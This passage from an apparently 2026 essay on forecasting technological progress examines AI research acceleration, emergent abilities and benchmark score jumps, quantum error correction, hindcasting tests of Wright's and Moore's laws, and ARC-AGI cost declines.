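Training time is another constraint. A discovery helps only a little until developers train a new model that uses it, and a large training run can take months. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026, and adding it made very fast progress less likely. Forethought replies that developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become four times as efficient, for example, a company could halve the length of a run and still double the run's effective compute. The delay would then slow the acceleration without preventing it.

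Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability also doubles the amount of research it can do in a month. If every new doubling requires 1.8 times as much research as the last, it takes $1.8 \div 2$, or 0.9, times as long, which is the 10% reduction in the first example. If it requires 2.2 times as much, each doubling takes 10% longer and progress slows, even though AI keeps getting better at research. Forethought's researchers think this multiple is probably below two at first, but historical data on algorithms are too sparse to settle such a small difference.

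Some of the recent speed may also come from gains that developers can make only once. Developers at first used only a small share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, so they could increase that share much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. The four-month doubling time that 80,000 Hours reported in October 2026 is eightfold growth a year, so any slowdown by then was small.

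METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of significant ones that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail. Mowshowitz agrees that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date.

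## Why scores stay near zero and then rise quickly

Forecasters can extend a trend, whether at a steady or a rising rate, only if scores have been changing. For many AI milestones, early scores stay near zero. Systems may be getting no closer to the goal, or they may be improving in ways the score does not measure. If they are improving, the score can later rise quickly even if the pace of work does not change.

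### Tasks with many steps

The simplest cause of a late rise is a task in which every step has to go right. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability $s$, and failures are independent, then the whole task succeeds with probability $s^{100}$. That is about 0.003% when $s$ is 90%, 37% when it is 99%, and 90% when it is 99.9%. Here is a system whose failure rate per step halves every year:

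| Years | Failure rate per step | Success on the whole task | Log-odds of success | −ln(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | −10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | −5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | −2.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.16% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.16 |

On a test of 200 such tasks, the system would almost certainly score zero at the start. After one year it would complete about one task, and after two years about 16.

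Log-odds, which straighten a logistic curve, do not straighten this one. They rise by 5.4 in the first year and by only 0.8 in the last. A forecaster who extended the first year's gain would expect 57% success after two years, when the true figure is 8%. The quantity that halves steadily is the negative logarithm of the success rate, because

$$-\ln(s^{n}) = n \times (-\ln s) \approx n \times \text{failure rate per step}$$

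So the right scale for extrapolation depends on why the score is low.

In practice, steps are rarely independent, and a system that detects its mistakes can go back and fix them. Suppose a system gets 90% of steps right on the first try, then learns to repair nine out of ten errors. Its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and its score on a 100-step task rises from 0.003% to 37%. A forecaster who tracked only first-try accuracy would see no reason for the jump, since that accuracy is still 90%.

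### Error correction in quantum computers

Quantum computing depends on error correction of this kind. Quantum computers store information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and each operation (a gate) can introduce an error. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. Researchers factored 15 on a quantum computer in 2001, but by August 2025 nobody had factored 21 on one.

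In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Craig Gidney (2025) explains that factoring 21 takes about 100 times as many gates as factoring 15. He is responding to people who take the failure to factor 21 as proof that the field has made no progress. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) puts the counts at 2,405 two-qubit gates to factor 21 and 21 gates to factor 15. If a single error ruins the result, a machine whose gates work 99.5% of the time would factor 15 in 90% of runs and 21 in about one run in 170,000. With gates that work 99.9% of the time, it would factor 21 in 9% of runs.

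Breaking RSA-2048, which relies on a 2,048-bit number, takes billions of gates, so better gates alone will not be enough. Engineers instead spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and correct errors. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

where $p$ is the physical error rate, $p_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold, and $d$ is the width of the grid of physical qubits. Each time the width grows by two, the logical error rate changes by a factor of $p/p_{\text{th}}$. If $p$ is twice the threshold, a bigger grid makes things worse. If $p$ is half the threshold, every enlargement halves the errors.

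*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 requires a logical error rate of about $10^{-14}$ per qubit and cycle. Ignoring the constant in the formula, hardware with a physical error rate at half the threshold would need a grid about 93 qubits wide, or about 17,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. At a tenth of the threshold, it would need a width of 27 and about 1,500 physical qubits. By contrast, improving the error rate from ten times the threshold to twice the threshold would not let the machine factor anything new.

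In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson therefore advises watching how reliably experimenters can apply a single two-qubit gate. Reliability of about 50% was impressive in the late 1990s, and about 90% was impressive later. Google's 2019 experiment reached 99.5%. When Aaronson wrote, the best figures were around 99.9%, and he expected error correction to start becoming practical at around 99.99%. On a log scale, the error rate had fallen nearly three-quarters of the way from 50% to 0.01%, while the factoring record had not changed. Aaronson has compared asking when someone will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion.

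Google's Willow chip then gave direct evidence of crossing the error-correction threshold. Aaronson explains in *The Google Willow thing* that the chip's logical qubit survived longer as Google enlarged the grid from 3×3 to 5×5 to 7×7. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, a forum discussion started by A_D_E_P_T, Gidney says he thinks factoring will be a reasonable benchmark later but is a bad one now, because factoring results barely change when error correction starts to work.

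The hardware requirements have also fallen. Aaronson writes in *That Financial Times QC skepticism piece* that the theory of error correction at first required gates five or six orders of magnitude better than anyone could build. Estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 have shrunk too. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate of 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) lowered this to under a million running for less than a week. *The Pinnacle Architecture* gives an estimate of fewer than 100,000 running for about a month, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives one of about 23,000 running for just over three days.

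The apparent 870-fold fall in five years compares estimates for different machines. The figure of 23,000 assumes a type of qubit that never suffers one of the two main kinds of error. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that the Pinnacle design needs connections between distant qubits and error-correcting codes that researchers have not simulated extensively. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that an eight-hour job would still need a million qubits, a twentieth of the 2021 estimate.

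Even with a good early measure and a well-understood threshold, the arrival date remains uncertain. In *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*, Aaronson found it hard to see why useful error-corrected quantum computers would not arrive within a decade, provided hardware kept improving at its recent pace, a condition he called "important and non-removable".

### Emergent abilities in language models

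Language models' scores can also stay flat and then rise suddenly, and researchers disagree about why. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating smaller models' scores.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP did much better.

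The most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and no major change of design, so GPT-3's flat scores did not mean that the task required a new design.

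Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, published in 2023, blame the scoring for most such jumps. If a model must get $L$ tokens right to earn a mark, and gets each right with probability $p$, its score is about $p^{L}$, the same formula as for a task with many steps. Take sums with five-digit answers:

| Digits right | Average number of wrong digits | Sums entirely right |
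|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When scored on whole answers, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance on whole answers, though its successes were too rare for the original, shorter tests to detect.

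"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the right option first. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the paper instead scored the probabilities the model gave to each option. The paper also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

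Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models already assigned higher probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that all-or-nothing marking of long answers could not explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, and that they could not tell from these probabilities when the score would rise.

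Later experiments support them on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese test still rose only after the model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues got the same result on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures and attributes them to a real reorganisation inside the model.

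The scoring explanation is therefore convincing for arithmetic but incomplete for multiple-choice knowledge tests. Even in arithmetic, the jump is real for anyone who uses the answers, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But a forecaster could have predicted the jump by counting correct digits.

### FrontierMath on a log-odds scale

FrontierMath's base set has about 300 problems in three tiers, all easier than the tier mentioned in the first section. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the base set rose from 2.0% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives 94% for September 2026.

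| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2.0% | −3.9 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The log-odds rose by 3.5 in about a year and then by 3.1 in about nine months, which is close to a straight line. Extending the first year's gain in log-odds would have predicted a score of about 91% for September 2026, compared with about 70% from extending the gain in percentage points.

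However, the test changed in between. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The 94% score almost certainly comes from the corrected version, since a score that high would be very unlikely on a test with so many faulty problems.

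The correction alone raised scores considerably. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2, its leading model at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists 67%, apparently for the corrected version of the same three tiers. That is a gain of 1.1 in log-odds.

With 67% as the starting point, the gain in log-odds up to September 2026 is 2.0, or 2.7 a year. The 2024 score also needs adjusting. If a third of the original problems were unanswerable, a score of 2% on the whole set was 3% on the sound problems, and the first year's gain becomes 4.2, so progress then slowed by about a third. But near 100%, small changes in the score change the log-odds a lot. If 3% of the corrected problems are still faulty, the later rate is 3.5 a year, so we can't tell from the data whether progress was steady or slowing.

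Progress was also more uneven than three points can show. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release. The 25% figure came from OpenAI's own run, and Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. By either score, o3 accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain in log-odds by the end of 2025.

Prior access to the problems is a less likely explanation for the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, but Epoch AI withholds some. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it could not. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

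The record suggests that small early gains deserved more attention than their size in percentage points implied. Todd, who had expected 32% by the end of 2026, admits that he did not fully appreciate this. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, but now regards it as equal to one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.7, compared with 0.2 for 10% to 12% and 0.8 for 10% to 20%.

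Even on the right scale, the rate of progress can change. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities rose by 6 points a year for models that did not use step-by-step reasoning and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Extending even a perfectly straight trend from before that month would have underestimated the later rate by more than half.

### How to detect a gain early

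#### Many attempts at each task

The most direct way to measure a very low success rate is to run more attempts. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a system fails all of 300 independent attempts, a forecaster can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, but cannot tell whether the rate is one in 200 or one in a billion.

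On FrontierMath's Tier 4, pooling different models' results gave a useful hint of the next high score. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best single score had been 19%, but models had collectively solved 13 of the 48 problems, or 27%. GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 31%. It solved 11 of those 13 problems and four that no model had solved before, so most of its score came from problems that models could already sometimes solve.

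GPT-5.4's success over repeated attempts gave only a limited hint of later scores. It solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten attempts, but later in 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others, which probably explains part of that gap.

Pooling attempts can also make faulty problems look like a limit on the models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs, found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that further attempts would bring the total to 70% at most. It assumed that no more than 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach. But if about a third were faulty, the models had already solved roughly 85% of the sound ones, and the faulty problems accounted for much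 of the apparent limit.

#### Extrapolation from smaller models

Developers can also train a series of small models and extend the trend to a larger one. OpenAI did this to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. It fitted the average logarithm of the success rate, which suits tasks with many steps, and left out problems that the small models never solved even with many attempts. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting the performance of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about five years' notice.

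That method needs small models that sometimes succeed. Snell and colleagues wanted to predict when an ability would appear while every available model still scored at chance. They fine-tuned weak models by training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance earlier than models given only a few examples in their instructions, and more training examples made the rise earlier still. The researchers measured this shift with different amounts of data and used it to estimate the point at which a model without fine-tuning would succeed.

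They fitted the method to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. It predicted the starting point accurately on all four tests, but with little notice:

| Test | How far ahead, in training compute | Notice if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
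| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

Predictions from even weaker models were wrong. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a harder programming test on which Meta's three LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because Meta's largest had 70 billion. They also warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

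#### Where these predictions break down

The forecast of GPT-4's programming score succeeded, but many test scores do not follow a predictable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relation between pretraining loss and score in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

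Scores on the same task could also show different trends in different studies. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models were too similar in ability, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models. Flat scores may therefore only mean that the forecaster has looked at too narrow a range.

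*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes attempts to predict task scores with more complex curves and with intermediate measures such as the probability of the correct answer, and concludes that reliable prediction remains a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that better scoring reduces the irregularities but doesn't eliminate them. It also reports that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. If so, forecasters can use loss to tell whether a new model has caught up with an older one, but not to predict when a model will first show a new ability.

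Predictions from compute can also fail because people find better ways to use a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites projections for the share of AI-written programs that would pass their tests. Increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one 90%. But the record pass rate was already higher than those figures, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

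### Which flat records are informative

A flat score is most informative when the forecaster can measure improvement in some component of the task and knows how that component affects the whole. Quantum computing meets both conditions, since experimenters can measure gate errors and know from theory roughly how low those errors must go. Multi-digit arithmetic does too, because the share of correct digits largely determines the share of correct sums.

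A low score above zero is less informative but still useful. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test with enough questions is evidence of progress, and a forecaster can extrapolate from it on a suitable scale. The resulting date may be badly wrong if the test has a hidden ceiling or the score depends on many steps, so it is worth trying more than one scale.

A forecaster who has only a run of zeros cannot tell whether the ability is one model away or decades away. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context. Its developers had no good reason to treat that as evidence against their design, but it would not have justified predicting that the next model would succeed either. Improvement in a component also does not help the forecast if nobody knows how it leads to the goal, as in Stuart Dreyfus's example of a monkey that climbs a tree and is said to be making progress toward landing on the moon.

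## How well cost trends have predicted other technologies

Forecasters may have years of cost data even when they can learn nothing from a run of zero scores. Researchers have used the histories of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, to test how far ahead forecasters can predict with such data.

Each of the two main rules began in a single industry. Theodore Wright's 1936 finding was about the labour needed to build each aircraft (*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, 2026). Early studies usually found that this labour fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, so the hundredth aircraft would take about 23% as much labour as the first. In 1965, Gordon Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for another ten years, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. Other researchers later applied both rules to the costs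 of many kinds of products.

### Tests on past data

The usual test of a forecasting rule is called hindcasting. A researcher fits the rule to data up to a past year, then compares its forecasts with what happened afterwards. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the full record.

Nagy and colleagues tested rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They began with six rules and kept five, which produced 37,745 forecast errors. Based on mid-range values from their error model, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year, a factor of 1.5 is about four years of progress and a factor of 3 is about ten.

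Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so knowing how erratic a technology's costs are matters more than picking the best rule. A rule combining Wright's and Moore's laws was dropped. It fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent forecasting errors, which suggests it had fitted chance variation in the data.

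Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested only Moore's law. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. Using only six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, which suggests most of the trends were fairly stable. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted.

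In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Farmer and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 of these technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the true figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to estimate that production, and errors in the estimate could easily outweigh this small advantage.

Wright's law and Moore's law agree when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. According to Lafond and colleagues, it usually does, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. If annual production grows by 10% a year on average, with a typical variation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. For solar panels, Wright's law gives a 23% fall in price with each doubling of cumulative production. At the past growth rate of production, that is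 an annual fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of the price, the same as under Moore's law.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution was a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift (the average yearly change), and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The estimates for solar panels are $\mu = -0.10$ and $K = 0.15$, so the cost falls by about 10% in an average year but rises in about one year in four.

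Shocks are permanent in this random walk model, so a shortage that raises the price by 15% also raises every later forecast by 15%. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a fixed trend line and assumed that the price would soon return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they take the latest value and add $\tau$ times the estimated drift. The result can be wrong because new shocks accumulate, which contributes $K^2\tau$ to the variance of the error. It can also be wrong because the drift is only an estimate. With $m$ yearly changes on record, the variance of that estimate is $K^2/m$, and extending it over $\tau$ years multiplies this by $\tau^2$. Together,

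$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

When a forecast covers a longer period than the data it is based on, uncertainty about the drift (the average rate of change) contributes more to the error than future shocks do. In a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, it accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

The actual errors had about twice the variance that this formula predicts. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so an unusually good year is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, $\theta$, for this persistence. If $A$ stands for the bracket in the formula above, the variance becomes

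$$K^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}A - 1\right)\right]$$

$\theta$ was set to 0.63 because that value matched the observed errors, so the agreement is less impressive than a prediction made in advance. Still, one number had to fit thousands of errors over 20 time spans. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25.

### The chance of a given solar price

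Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with. Suppose the milestone is a price of $0.30 in 2013 dollars. Their formula gives these forecasts:

| Year | Median price | 95% range | Chance of $0.30 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 50% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 75% |

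For 2030, for example, the median price is $0.82 \times e^{-1.7}$, or $0.15, and the standard deviation of the log price is 1.03. A price of $0.30 is 0.67 standard deviations above the median, so there is a 75% chance that the price will be $0.30 or less.

A forecaster who gave only the date "2023" would hide a one-in-seven chance that the price would already be that low in 2018 and a one-in-four chance that it would still be higher in 2030. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that the 2023 price was about $0.26 in 2020 dollars. That is close to the median forecast, but the range was so wide that it would have included the actual price even if the median had been much less accurate.

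The formula also gives a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If future shocks were the only source of uncertainty, the chance would be 0.3%. Uncertainty about the drift raises it to 1.3%, and persistent shocks raise it to 5%. With the lower value of $\theta$, it would be 3%.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, so fast progress does not make dates much easier to predict. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year has typical yearly shocks of about 0.10, equal to one year's progress. If the log cost falls by 0.50 a year, the shocks are about 0.40, equal to 0.8 years' progress.

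### Comparisons with expert forecasts

The main alternative to extending a trend is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their estimates. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from various past years against costs in 2019. The forecasts covered nuclear power, onshore and offshore wind, solar panels and two kinds of cell for making hydrogen from water, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*.

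Forecasts based on Wright's or Moore's law did better overall than the experts' forecasts. Their medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But both kinds of forecast underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market changes across the energy sector were the likely cause. They caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied related technologies over one period, so the six technologies are not independent tests.

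Experts have repeatedly been too pessimistic about the costs of solar power and batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks that pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. A year later, *Clean technology cost projections* described many projections as overly pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested to Quartz in 2021 that part of the reason is social, because experts who predict an 80% fall in ten years risk being "laughed out of the room", even though solar costs have fallen that quickly before.

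Forecasts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Adjusting them on the assumption that experts always underestimate progress would have made them even worse. Overconfidence is a more consistent fault. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give.

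### Costs that rose or stopped falling

Nuclear and solar power both began in the 1950s, but their costs went in opposite directions. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive, while solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, so even if the power stations were free, the electricity would not be cheap unless they also burned much less coal.

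A technology's total cost can fall even when part of it does not. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind farms into turbines and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the overall decline slows. They forecast that wind power will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. For solar power, both kinds of cost have fallen by about 12% a year, and they forecast $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

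Even that forecast assumes the solar trend continues. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Wright's law would then predict slower cost declines, and Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar power would cost $12–15 in 2050 instead of $8. Past data cannot show which law to trust in that situation. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

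Trends can also get steeper, as the trend in sequencing costs did after 2008. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into space follows Wright's law closely, but around 2010 costs began to fall faster with each doubling. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately, but their error figures include the breaks in their data, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

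### What the tests leave out

#### Technologies that failed

The databases contain mostly successful products. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of uninterrupted data, which excludes anything that manufacturers abandoned early. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize, because the full record showed no significant improvement. An early forecaster could not have known which technologies to remove. Farmer and Lafond's error figures therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster with a new technology should expect larger errors.

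Lafond and colleagues warn of the same bias in their data, which came from experience curves that other researchers had chosen to publish. They think it almost certainly explains why early studies kept finding that costs fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. In their data, the fall per doubling ranges from 5% for wind turbines to 44% for transistors, and is even larger for some slow-growing products.

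#### Cause and correlation

Learning by producing is a common explanation for Wright's law, but it is only one reason costs can fall as production grows. Lower prices increase demand, so falling costs can cause production to grow, and research and larger factories can also lower costs. For American milk, the cost measure in the database fell by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7%. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives an 83% fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production, but this is not good evidence that doubling production would cause such a fall.

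Whether production itself lowers costs matters most to someone who wants to change when a technology becomes cheap. If it does, a government can make a product cheap sooner by buying more of it now, but those purchases will have little effect if costs fall for other reasons. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, the correlation between production and cost may be enough.

#### Inventions

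These tests covered only products that already existed. No one in 1940 could have used a price trend for solar panels to predict when someone would build the first practical panel. Forecasts of breakthroughs have a weaker record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review*'s picks for coming breakthroughs were poor predictions, and recommends tracking how quickly existing technologies improve.

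More data does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested yearly predictions of whether the best performance on a capability would advance. Adding 20 indicators about products to four measures of past advances made the predictions less accurate in most years from 2005 to 2023.

Even after a technology has been invented, its first few years of cost data are a poor guide to later costs. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for hydrogen equipment can differ greatly even when they assume the same learning rate, depending on whether they assume that experience with one design or in one country lowers costs elsewhere. One partial solution is to ask experts how complex a design is and how much each unit must be customised, then use the learning rates of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current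 and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the cost ranges from this method overlapped 83–100% with actual costs for three energy technologies. But those technologies were already well known when researchers made the comparison.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence applies most directly to the price of computing hardware. The tests included transistors and memory chips, whose costs fell for decades. But hardware prices are only one of three trends in an affordability forecast such as Cotra's, and her largest error was in another, the efficiency of algorithms. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, is starting to study how quickly AI spreads and improves.

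The error formula also shows how uncertain forecasts from a short record are. Suppose a measure of AI progress has seven annual values and is about as erratic, relative to its trend, as the technologies in the database. If its trend puts a milestone five years away, the formula gives a standard error of roughly three to four years. Adding more AI systems from the same seven years would do little to reduce this error, because the estimated drift in a random walk depends only on the first and last values. The forecaster needs a longer record.

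## What the price of an AI capability has shown

The first AI system to do a hard task often does it at a price nobody would pay for routine work. Forecasters disagree about how soon such an ability becomes cheap and common. Most products in the cost databases took decades to become cheap, but in AI, the price of reaching one particular test score fell from thousands of dollars to a few cents in less than two years.

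### A score that went from $4,560 to two cents

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Language models' scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

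In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, try a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, on 100 unpublished puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, and it advised readers to plan for AI to compete with that price fairly soon.

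The table shows what happened next. The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for the next three models, which come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

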